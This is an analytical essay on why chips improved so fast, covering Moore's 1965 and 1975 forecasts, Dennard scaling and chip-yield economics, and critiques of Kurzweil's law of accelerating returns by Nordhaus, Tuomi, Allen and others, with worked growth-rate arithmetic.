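# What Sustains Accelerating Returns in a Technology: Exploitable Properties, Demand and Feedback in Computing and AI

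## Moore's law and three conditions for growth of its kind

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, at first every year and later about every two years. A chip, or integrated circuit, carries transistors (tiny electronic switches) and other circuit parts on one piece of silicon. The law is an observed pattern, not a law of physics, and it described the chip industry for about half a century. Chris Mack, a specialist in printing chips, estimates in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that the price of one transistor fell over that time from $30 to roughly a billionth of a dollar.

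Most technologies have no such record. The reasons chips do matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because some forecasts of AI take the history of chips as their model. Three explanations recur: chips had a physical property that engineers could exploit repeatedly, buyers paid for every round of improvement, and each generation of chips helped to produce the next.

### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

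In April 1965, the trade magazine *Electronics* published a short article by Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of silicon chips. His evidence was a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, tracked the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, which is smaller than the number that could physically fit. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a fatal defect, and past some point the cost of scrapped chips outweighs the savings. In 1965 the cheapest point was about 50 components. It had been doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which gave 65,000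 components by 1975. This was a bold extrapolation from five data points, but it held up well. By Mack's count, the memory chip that Intel (which Moore co-founded in 1968) was preparing in 1975 had some 32,000 components.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three multiplied factors. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had let designers pack components about 32 times more densely. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mainly removing wasted space between components. Designers had by then removed most of that waste, and he expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four.

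Larger chip area contributed a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings, and finer lines contributed a factor of 32, or 5 doublings. Together they supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that the new pace "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade.

Many later accounts give the doubling time as eighteen months. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, even attributes that figure to the 1975 paper, which gives two years. The size of the revision from one year to two deserves more attention. Ten years of annual doubling multiply the count by 1,024, while ten years of doubling every two years multiply it by 32. For similar reasons, Mollick (2006) finds the law's reputation as a stable measure curious. The revision was also a slowdown, which matters when people cite Moore's law as a case of acceleration.

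### Steady, accelerating and S-shaped growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage a year, which gives a constant doubling time. If a chip starts with N₀ components and the count doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

With T = 2, the count grows about 41% a year, since the square root of two is about 1.41. Over fifty years it doubles 25 times, which multiplies it by 2²⁵, or about 33 million. Growth of 2% a year multiplies a quantity by 2.7 over the same period.

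Taking logarithms of both sides gives log₂N = log₂N₀ + t/T, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. This is why people plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 50 to 100 is the same as from 5,000 to 10,000. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and any change in the percentage growth rate appears as a bend.

(A trap for anyone comparing sources: some writers report the slope in natural logarithms as if it were the annual percentage. Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, gives 46% a year for an eighteen-month doubling. That is the slope, and the increase from one year to the next is 59%.)

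In accelerating growth, the doubling time shortens and the line on the logarithmic plot bends upward. Suppose the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. However many doublings one counts, they take less than 40 years in total, so the formula reaches infinity in year 40. No real technology can do that, so a curve of this type must break down at some point. In a milder version, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed for information technology, the doubling time falls by a fixed percentage each calendar year and never reaches zero.

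There is evidence that progress in information technology has accelerated over long spans. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six series of record performance in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant growth rate in all six, but could not settle which shape should replace it. A curve that heads for infinity fitted well, as did two straight segments joined at a single break, and Kurzweil's milder shape came a close third. A single break would mean that the growth rate rose once and then stayed constant. The data show that progress sped up at some time between punch cards and optical disks, but leave open whether it speeds up continually.

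An S-curve looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. In the standard (logistic) form, the growth rate is r × (1 − y/K), where y is the present level, K the ceiling and r the initial rate. The growth rate is still 99% of its initial value when y is at 1% of the ceiling, and 90% when y is at 10%. Measurements are rarely good enough to detect such a small shortfall, so no one can tell from the early data alone whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve.

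Rapid growth can stall, as it did for the speed of intercontinental travel. By Smil's figures, that speed rose from about 35 km/h for ocean liners in 1900 to 885 km/h for the Boeing 707 in 1958, or 5.6% a year. Another fifty years at that rate would have brought it to about 13,500 km/h. Instead, the Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707.

An S-curve can also describe a technology's adoption rather than its performance. In *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means for the Future* (Supply Side Liberal, 2021), the economist Miles Kimball suggests that a technology may improve at a fairly constant rate for decades while its adoption follows an S-curve, rising steeply once the technology has clearly overtaken its rival. Rapid adoption is therefore poor evidence of rapid improvement.

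### How rare the speed of chips is

Smil estimates that most of the technologies that feed, power and move people improve by 1.5 to 3% a year. He cites annual gains of 2% in American corn yields since 1950 and 2.5% in the fuel economy of new American cars between 1973 and 2014. He chose these examples himself, and someone with a different thesis could have picked others.

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to estimate how fast every technology improves. They sorted American patents into 1,757 domains, each a body of inventions that serve one function by the same scientific principles. Hardly any of these domains has a long record of measured performance, so they extrapolated from 30 that do. For those 30, researchers had plotted the logarithm of performance (transistors per chip, for example, or watts per kilogram of engine)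 against time and taken the slope as the rate of improvement. Of the patent features that Singh and colleagues examined, centrality best predicted this rate. Technologies improve faster when their patents cite inventions that are central to the whole citation network. Benson and Magee had earlier used different patent measures in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (2015) and reached a correlation of 0.76 with measured rates.

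Across all domains, the method gives rates from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. About 83% of domains fall below 25%, and more than 60% fall below 12.5%. The 19% average that Kimball cites is therefore well above the typical rate, because a few very fast domains pull it up. Some 201 domains, about one in nine, have rates above the 36.5% assigned to chips. The later published version has nearly the same spread, and its fast domains are mostly software and algorithms, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

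One in nine is uncommon but hardly unique, and it should make one a little wary of calling chips a miracle. But software is also a field where, as Singh concedes, hardly anyone has measured performance over long periods, so the fast end of the range is the least tested. The 30 technologies with real records allow a check, since Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, list both figures. Converted from slopes into yearly percentages, some of them are:

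| Technology | Measured, % a year | Predicted from patents, % a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optical telecommunication | 92 | 45 |
| Microprocessors | 44 | 55 |
| Electronic computation | 39 | 177 |
| Aircraft | 13 | 6 |
| Electric motors | 3 | 8 |

The predictions put fast technologies above slow ones fairly well and miss individual rates by a factor of two or more, so the overall distribution deserves more trust than any single entry. (The aircraft series multiplies passengers by speed and ends in 1975. Bigger cabins raise it, and most of the stagnation in speed came too late to lower it.)

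Of the 30 technologies measured, 16 have slopes below 0.15, compared with 0.363 for microprocessors. Six improved faster than microprocessors, but one of these is memory chips, and three more are wireless links or medical scanners, which depend heavily on chips. Most of the slow technologies also fit a straight line on the logarithmic plot. Electric motors, for example, have improved by a roughly constant percentage for a century. Since constant percentage growth is common, the main thing to explain about chips is why they improved by more than 40% a year for decades.

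### The three conditions

An exploitable property is a feature of a technology that yields a further gain each time engineers make the same kind of change. In chips, that change was shrinking the components. Reducing a component's length and width by 30% cuts its area by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit in the same space, and engineers can then repeat the process. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so designers did not have to sacrifice either to fit more on a chip. A technology lacks such a property if every gain requires a new invention, or if improving one aspect makes another too much worse. Both problems limited travel speed. It rose to 885 km/h through switches from ships to propeller aircraft and then to jets, and near the speed of sound air resistance climbs so steeply that going slightly faster takes much more fuel.

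For growth as fast and long as that of chips, some such property looks necessary, since the alternative is an unbroken supply of unrelated breakthroughs. The property can change along the way. When cleverness ran out in the 1970s, finer lines and larger chips continued the growth at about half the pace. A technology can also have such a property to a greater or lesser degree. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) starts from models in which the improvement rate is inversely proportional to how strongly a technology's parts interact, meaning how far a change to one part forces changes to others. Few would call the property sufficient. Mack attributes much of the law's persistence to shrinking but still insists that nothing about the law was inevitable.

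Sustained demand means that buyers will pay enough for each improvement to finance the next. A large market for the existing product isn't sufficient if customers won't pay extra for a better one. Moore included this condition in his forecast. He said the share of working chips could rise as far as was "economically justified", and in 1975 he applied the same condition to reducing defects. Concorde lacked this kind of demand. The airliner flew at about twice the speed of sound, but too few passengers would pay enough to finance a successor.

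When each round of improvement costs more than the last, demand is necessary almost by definition, because somebody has to pay. The buyers need not be consumers; NASA and the American military were almost the only real customers for the first chips. But the evidence suggests that demand is not sufficient. Solar panels and nuclear reactors both produce electricity for sale, yet Kimball cites work by the complexity researcher Doyne Farmer's group which found that the cost per watt of solar power has fallen to 0.1% of its level seventy years earlier, while that of nuclear power has risen. Singh and colleagues also found that the number of patents in a domain explains almost none of the variation in how fast technologies improve. If patenting roughly follows spending, then spending alone doesn't produce rapid improvement.

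Feedback is any route by which an improvement makes the next one cheaper, faster or better funded. Computers help to design chips, a possibility Moore raised in 1965, and sales of one generation pay for research on the next. A shared expectation about the pace of progress is also a form of feedback, because it leads firms to invest to meet it. In a 1996 interview quoted by Schaller, Moore said firms knew they would fall behind if they left the curve: "So it sort of drives itself." Aviation had financial feedback, since airliner sales paid for new airliners, but it lacked most of the technical feedback, because a faster aircraft does very little to help anyone design a still faster one.

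Writers are vaguest about the importance of feedback, which depends on the kind of growth. Steady exponential growth does not logically require it. If the count doubles every two years, growth is exponential whatever causes the doubling, and outside help may be enough. For instance, better lasers did much to make finer circuits possible, and the centrality measure may well pick up this kind of borrowing. Feedback can still help, perhaps a great deal when each round of improvement is harder than the last. For the growth rate to keep rising, however, something has to make the rounds come sooner or bring larger gains, and an outside push can do that only while the push itself keeps growing. Feedback therefore comes close to being necessary for lasting acceleration. It is not sufficient, because a loop will fade out if each improvement gives the next a weaker boost than it received.

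## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, premise by premise

The law of accelerating returns is Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology improves exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats Moore's law as one instance of this broader law. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Plain doubling every ten years gives about 15,000, but he also assumes that the doubling speeds up. He calls the end point the singularity, a period of change too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

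Kurzweil gives no unit for "progress" in general, so nobody can check his figure of 20,000 years. For computing, however, he offers equations and a century of data.

### The five premises

Kurzweil's argument comes down to five premises:

1. Each stage of a technology supplies better tools for building the next stage.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.
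3. Any one method of doing a job (a "paradigm", such as shrinking transistors on a chip) gives exponential growth until its potential runs out, and then levels off.
4. A new paradigm then takes over, and exponential growth continues.
5. The pattern holds for every evolutionary process, which for Kurzweil includes both biological evolution and all of technology.

Feedback is the condition Kurzweil states most explicitly. In a restatement of the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he describes how engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later computers worked out many details of their successors' designs.

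Kurzweil's argument includes demand only as "resources". He assumes that a technology attracts more money as it gets better, but he doesn't say who pays or why they would keep paying. This omission matters because when a product becomes cheaper, people may spend less on it in total, unless they buy enough more of it to offset the lower price.

Kurzweil's premises cover the exploitable property only with the word "potential". He never explains what gives one paradigm more potential than another, so his premises don't explain why microprocessors improved by more than 40% a year and electric motors by about 3%. That is a serious problem for the claim that the law covers all of technology. His examples are DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications, the growth of the Internet and miniaturization, all of which were improving or spreading very fast in 2001. They can't establish that the law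 holds for slow technologies, and most technologies are slow. Even within computing, progress doesn't always speed up. Price indexes for memory chips fell by about 41% a year in the late 1970s but by only 19% a year between 1986 and 1996.

### Which assumption makes growth accelerate

Kurzweil's mathematical model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power:

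V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

(The second line is in the notation of *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix in which Kurzweil reworked the model for his book *The Singularity Is Near*.) Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and the solution is

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

The growth rate, c₁c₂, is constant. Better computers produce knowledge, which in turn produces better computers. This feedback loop alone yields only steady exponential growth, which Kurzweil calls a "regular Moore's Law".

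To get acceleration, he adds spending. He lets the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N × V. The equation becomes

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W.

Now the growth rate is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises by a fixed percentage each year. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The 2001 essay uses the same name for a formula that has only t² in the exponent, where the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year and not by a fixed percentage. The 2005 version corrects this.)

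All the acceleration therefore comes from c₄, the growth rate of spending, which is an input to the model. If spending levels off, the technology's growth rate stops rising. Kurzweil says spending rises because the technology improves, but his equations don't include that link.

The appendix also tries versions in which feedback alone produces acceleration:

| Assumption about how knowledge grows | Result |
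| --- | --- |
| In proportion to W | Constant growth rate |
| In proportion to W, with spending that rises exponentially | Growth rate rises by a fixed percentage a year |
| In proportion to W + W ln W | Growth rate rises with the logarithm of knowledge, which again gives a double exponential |
| In proportion to W² | W reaches infinity at a finite date |

Kurzweil rejects the last case because infinite knowledge seems impossible with finite matter and energy. He prefers the logarithmic term by analogy with networks such as the Internet, whose value he assumes grows as n log n for n users. The analogy is a guess about how ideas combine. Small changes to this assumption produce anything from Moore's law to infinity, so it has to be chosen using data.

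His data allow one check on the spending mechanism. Kurzweil fits the twentieth-century record with

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

On this curve, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, so the growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year. In the spending model, the growth rate rises exactly as fast as spending on computing, so that spending should also have grown by about 1.2% a year. The appendix puts it at about one trillion dollars a year in 2005. Growth of 1.2% a year would then imply spending of about $300 billion in 1905, which is far too high for an industry that consisted of a few makers of adding machines and tabulators.

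Actual spending must have grown many times faster than 1.2% a year, but computing did not accelerate to match, so the model greatly overstates how much extra spending accelerates progress. One likely reason is that advances became harder to find. Another is that engineers, whom the equations leave out, did most of the designing, so doubling a calculator's speed in 1920 did not double the rate at which people learned to build calculators.

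### What the chart of five paradigms can show

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers. It plots the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, after adjustment for inflation, on a logarithmic scale. The machines belong to five paradigms:

- electromechanical calculators, such as those used in the 1890 American census
- machines built from relays (switches moved by electromagnets)
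- vacuum-tube computers
- computers built from separate transistors
- computers built from integrated circuits

Kurzweil reports that the points on the chart bend upward, with computing power per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who extended the chart to 2016 in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), calls it perhaps the most important chart in the technology business.

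In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus assembled a larger record to test the curve against. He collected price and performance figures for 253 devices and measured how many standard computations each could do per second, with hand calculation as the baseline. The two records are not fully independent, because both draw on the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, but Nordhaus added his own data on the early machines.

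Nordhaus's results support Kurzweil for the period after the Second World War. The cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year between 1945 and 1980 and 64% a year after 1980. These rates correspond to halving times of 1.9 and 1.1 years, close to Kurzweil's two years and one year. Nordhaus also confirms that rapid progress in computing began well before Moore's forecast.

Nordhaus and Kurzweil disagree sharply about the years before the war. Nordhaus finds that computing improved by only about 3% a year from hand calculation until the 1940s, which is probably close to the average for the whole economy. If that rate held between 1910 and 1940, performance per dollar rose about two and a half times, whereas Kurzweil's fitted curve shows a thousand-fold rise. Nordhaus warns of large errors in the early data, but the estimates for a machine can differ by a factor of three,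 which is far too little to explain the gap.

Nordhaus finds a sharp break around 1944 where Kurzweil draws a smooth bend. Growth then slowed to 22% a year in the 1970s, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and sped up again in the 1980s. The record therefore looks more like a slow era followed by a fast one, with some variation within the fast era. Forecasters can easily extrapolate a smooth acceleration, but a break in the 1940s gives no reason to expect another. Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish between such shapes in their longer series.

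The choice of machines is another weakness. The sources listed for the 2005 version of the chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, are largely timelines, illustrated histories and magazine retrospectives, which cover the machines people remember, mostly the successful ones. The unit of measurement is also unreliable over so long a span, since the tabulator used in the 1890 census could count cards but couldn't subtract or multiply.

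The projections beyond 2000 switch to another unit, the simpler calculations needed to simulate connections in a neural network (a program loosely modelled on brain cells). Kurzweil takes these to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. He estimates that the switch is equivalent to about six years of progress, so part of the forecast growth comes from counting easier calculations.

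### Tuomi's challenge to the data

The innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore's law "never was valid". He checked the published figures against each version of the popular claim that chips, computing power, or computing power per dollar double every eighteen months.

Transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors grew irregularly. They doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium families of the 1990s. They then jumped when Intel moved fast memory onto the processor chip. The speed ratings that Intel published until 1995 doubled in a little over three years.

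Prices didn't fit the eighteen-month rule either. Tuomi reviewed studies that adjust computer prices for quality and found that, by the early 1990s, they reported falls of 20 to 30% a year. He mistakenly converts these into a halving every 45 to 32 months, which are the doubling times for growth at those rates. A price that falls by 20 to 30% a year halves every 37 to 23 months, which is still slower than eighteen months, but by much less than Tuomi's figures suggest.

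KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced a public debate between Kurzweil and Tuomi at that year's Accelerating Change conference. Kurzweil's main defence was already in his essay, which argues that transistor counts are the wrong measure and that computing speed per dollar is better because it captures every kind of innovation, including cleverer designs. His 2005 appendix still gives the same doubling times of three years, two years and one year.

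I think Kurzweil chose the right measure, and irregular transistor counts do little to weaken a claim about speed per dollar. They do little to weaken Moore's law either. Tuomi's own end points, 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000, imply one doubling about every two years. Moore forecast that pace in 1975, so only the eighteen-month version of his law fails.

The price evidence also counts against Kurzweil less than Tuomi suggests. In one series he cites, quality-adjusted desktop prices fell 18% a year up to 1989, 34% a year in the early 1990s and 41% a year in the late 1990s, so if anything the decline accelerated. Nordhaus, who timed computations directly instead of adding up the value of components, found much faster price falls than the official statistics show.

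Two of Tuomi's points remain valid. One is that "computing power" has no single meaning, so the growth rate depends on the test. For the late 1990s, estimates of the change in PC prices ranged from a fall of more than 30% a year to an increase, depending on how the prices were adjusted. The other is that Kurzweil's arithmetic does not explain the yearly doubling. Kurzweil reasons that the number of transistors doubles every two years and that the circuits also run twice as fast, because electrons have less distance to travel, so power quadruples. But doubling the number of transistors in a given area shortens distances by only about 30%, which on this reasoning makes circuits 1.4 times as fast. In practice, the clock speed of personal computers rose about four-fold in their first decade, whereas doubling every two years would have meant a 32-fold rise. Even so, computing did become cheaper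 almost as fast as Kurzweil claims.

Growth with a slower doubling time is still exponential, but the slower pace can make a forecast of when it will reach a given level badly wrong. The economist Arnold Kling made this point about Kurzweil after reading Tuomi. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, around 2023. Reaching that level from his curve's value in 2000 takes about 23 doublings, which gives a date of 2023 at one doubling a year, 2046 at one every two years, and 2069 at one every three years.

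### Whether a new paradigm always arrives

Kurzweil concedes that Moore's law must end. In 2001 he predicted that it would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. The law of accelerating returns holds after that only if another paradigm takes over, so the long-range forecast depends on the replacement premise.

Kurzweil's proposed mechanism, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, is that the pressure to find a new paradigm grows as the limits of the current one become apparent. He writes that transistors came along when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still maintain the vacuum.

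The dates don't fit this story well. By Nordhaus's chronology, the first electronic automatic computer, the vacuum-tube ENIAC, appeared in 1946. The transistor was invented in 1947, long before anyone had pushed tube computers to their limits, and entered computers between 1953 and 1956. The first chip came only a few years after the first transistor computers. Neither replacement arrived just as a mature technology ran out, as a successor to the chip would have to when Moore's law ends.

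All four replacements on the chart also fall within a few decades around the Second World War. Computers have since run on integrated circuits for more than sixty years. Kurzweil's own list of paradigms is therefore inconsistent with his claim that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade.

Four paradigm replacements are a small sample. If we treat them as four successes in four independent trials, Laplace's rule of succession, (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), puts the chance of a fifth at 5/6. That estimate is too high, because Kurzweil chose computing for its success. In intercontinental travel, for example, no new paradigm has replaced the jet.

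Still, past successions give some reason for optimism. A large industry can afford to investigate many alternatives at once, and Kurzweil listed several in 2001, including nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing. But funding the search doesn't guarantee that a suitable successor exists. It would also have to be cheap enough, arrive soon enough and have plenty of room for further improvement. And it would have to compete with a technology that has been refined for sixty years, whereas the transistor competed with computers that had only recently left the laboratory.

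Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional computing, with circuits built in layers, and he called this "obvious". He was partly right. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, and AI processors perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel, as he said future computers would. But these chips are still integrated circuits, so they could be called either the sixth paradigm or a late stage of the fifth. If both labels are acceptable, the replacement premise becomes very hard to refute.

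His later statements changed little. Kurzweil (2020), in *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, reissued older essays with the five paradigms, the yearly doubling and the move to three dimensions unchanged. One essay still puts the end of Moore's law "about 12 years" away. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps 2045 as the date of the singularity.

### The complexity brake

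Kurzweil accepts that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. In 2001 he thought the most compelling way to get that software was to scan the human brain and copy its design. The best-known objection to his forecast is to this step. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published it in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*.

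Allen and Greaves argue that better AI software requires a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that progress toward it is slowed by a "complexity brake". The more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find between its parts, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). This conflicts with Kurzweil's premises, in which each advance makes the next one easier.

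AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves' argument in steps. The software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. They think a detailed understanding is unlikely by 2045, because science would have to accelerate massively. The complexity brake applies mainly to that route, so their conclusion holds only if the other two also fail.

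In one of the essays he reissued in 2020, Kurzweil answers that the brain "is not of infinite complexity". He points out that scanners are improving exponentially and that researchers already have working models of several dozen brain regions. This is true, but it concerns the tools rather than the difficulty of the task. If the problem also grows exponentially harder, progress may be fast, slow or steady, depending on how that rate compares with the rate at which scanners improve.

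Lincoln Cannon (2011) gives a different reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that a good enough scan would let people simulate a brain without understanding it. This only partly avoids the brake, because someone must still know which details the scan has to capture.

AI made its great advances of the 2020s without a theory of the brain or a copy of one. Developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, an approach closest to building something from scratch. Kurzweil partly anticipated this, since he also predicted in 2001 that computers would learn by reading the world's literature. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but AI could improve without advances in that field.

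The general form of the objection is harder to dismiss, because research in any field can get more difficult over time. We can add this to Kurzweil's model by assuming that knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W^(1−b), where b measures how quickly research gets harder. If b is zero, the model is Kurzweil's original loop, and the percentage growth rate is constant. If b is above zero, that rate falls as knowledge accumulates, and feedback alone no longer sustains even steady exponential growth.

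If spending then rises by a constant percentage s each year, the growth rate settles at roughly s/b. For example, with spending up 10% a year and b = 0.5, technology improves by about 20% a year as long as spending keeps growing. Economists start from much the same trade-off when they model research returns. This version fits the history of computing better than Kurzweil's own, because it allows spending to grow enormously while the pace of improvement rises only a little.

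## The exploitable property that chips had

Kurzweil never explained why one technology has more room to improve than another. For chips, the geometry of the transistor explains much of it. For about thirty years, that geometry meant that each round of shrinking brought several benefits at once.

### Why a smaller transistor was a better one

Most chips use a type of transistor called the MOSFET, a switch with no moving parts. Current flows through a short channel of silicon between two terminals. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulator. When the voltage on the gate passes a threshold, the gate draws charge into the channel and the switch turns on. One transistor switches the next by charging its gate, and the time this takes limits how fast the chip can run.

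Shortening the channel alone spoils the switch. The electrical influence of the far terminal spreads under the gate, and the transistor turns on at too low a voltage. At IBM, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, set out a way around this. Divide every dimension by the same number k, including the thickness of the insulator. Divide the voltages by k as well, and multiply the doping (the concentration of added atoms that controls how the silicon conducts) by k. This recipe became known as Dennard scaling, and its benefits follow in a few steps:

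1. The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by k, so the field is unchanged and charge moves through the channel at the same speed.
2. The current per unit of channel width therefore stays the same. The channel is k times narrower, so the total current falls by k.
3. The gate's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. That is (1/k²)/(1/k), or 1/k.
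4. The charge needed to switch the gate is capacitance times voltage, or 1/k². The current that delivers it has fallen only to 1/k, so switching takes 1/k of the time.
5. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses 1/k² as much. But k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, and the power per unit area doesn't change.

The usual 30% cut in length corresponds to k = 1.4:

| Quantity | Factor | With k = 1.4 |
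| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 |
| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |
| Energy per switching operation | 1/k³ | 0.36 |

So the manufacturer got twice as many transistors in the same area, each 40% faster, and the chip ran no hotter. Multiplying density by speed gives k³, or 2.7 times as many switching operations per second from the same piece of silicon.

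Dennard and colleagues tested the recipe with k = 5, which shortened the channel from 5 micrometres to 1. When they plotted the small transistor's measurements on axes with voltage and current scaled down by a factor of five, the curves nearly matched those of the large one. They attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, since heavier doping slowed the charge by about 10%. They also found that one property did not scale, the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off. This leakage later ended Dennard scaling.

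### Why the cheapest chip kept getting bigger

Dennard scaling describes working transistors, but a manufacturer also has to decide how many to put on a chip, knowing that some chips will be faulty. Moore's answer in 1965 was the number that minimized the cost per component.

A simplified model shows how that number moves. Suppose that making a chip costs C, and that each component has a small probability a of a fatal defect. A chip with n components then works with a probability of about e^(−an), and the cost per component on a working chip is

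C × e^(an) / n.

The cost per component is lowest at n = 1/a. If 2% of components are defective, the cheapest size is 50 components per chip, which was Moore's figure for 1965. A chip with 25 would cost 21% more per component, and one with 100 would cost 36% more. If the factory halves its defect rate to 1%, the cheapest size rises to 100 components, and each component costs half as much as before.

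Better yields (larger shares of working chips) therefore reduced scrap and made it worthwhile to build more complex chips. Shrinking the components also favored complex chips, because specks of dust land at random on the silicon, and a component with half the area is about half as likely to catch one. But factories had to become cleaner, because a speck too small to harm a large component can ruin a small one.

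In the model, a chip costs the same whatever it contains. This is roughly right when smaller components leave room for more of them on a chip of the same size. It also requires the cost of processing a given area of silicon to rise more slowly than density, which has become doubtful in recent years.

### Kelly's thesis: fast progress comes from scaling down

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, generalized from chips in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, a 2009 essay on The Technium. He collected technologies whose performance doubled at regular intervals, ranging from 8 to 30 months, and noticed that all of them involved making something smaller.

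His explanation is that a larger or faster machine needs more energy, which is expensive, whereas information has hardly any minimum size. Kelly repeats Moore's joke that an airliner that had improved like a chip would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel, but would be the size of a shoebox. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a digital circuit only has to tell a 0 from a 1, so it can represent the same bit with less and less material. Airliners can't improve in the same way because passengers stay the same size and the energy in a litre of fuel is fixed.

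Kelly calls his examples "quickly found", and most come from computing and related fields, so they suggest the thesis more than they support it. He also calls the straight line of Moore's law "acceleration", and denies that electric motors improve exponentially, though they improve by a steady 3% a year. He tends to count only steep exponentials as exponentials, which matters for some of the cases below.

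**Aircraft** mostly fit, since airliner speeds stalled near the speed of sound. Kelly's own opening story is a partial exception. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the record speeds of aircraft, and according to Kelly the curve pointed to orbital speed by 1957, the year Sputnik was launched. But in his figures the record rose from 6.8 km/h in 1903 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, or about 11% a year, and at that steady rate it would have reached orbital speed (some 28,000 km/h) only around 1983. The forecasters must have assumed that growth would speed up, and their forecast came true only because of rockets, a different technology.

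**Batteries** fit if the measure is energy stored per kilogram. Kelly rejects the usual explanation that batteries improve slowly because they depend on chemistry, since making chips is chemistry too. He has a point, but chips and batteries use chemistry for different purposes. A battery stores energy in its atoms, so storing more takes either more atoms or a different reaction. Brooks notes that Moore excluded energy storage from his 1965 forecast, and the physicist Fred Schlachter makes the chemical argument in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology*. But lithium-ion packs did become roughly 90% cheaper during the 2010s, with no comparable rise in the energy they hold.

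DNA sequencing fits reasonably well. Rob Carlson, a biophysicist who tracked its cost, told Kelly that most of the decline came from running reactions in parallel, new methods and cheaper reagents, and that better computers contributed only a little. Running many more reactions at once generally means making each one smaller. But the decline was far from regular. From about 2008, new machines cut costs much faster than Moore's law for several years, and then the pace slowed.

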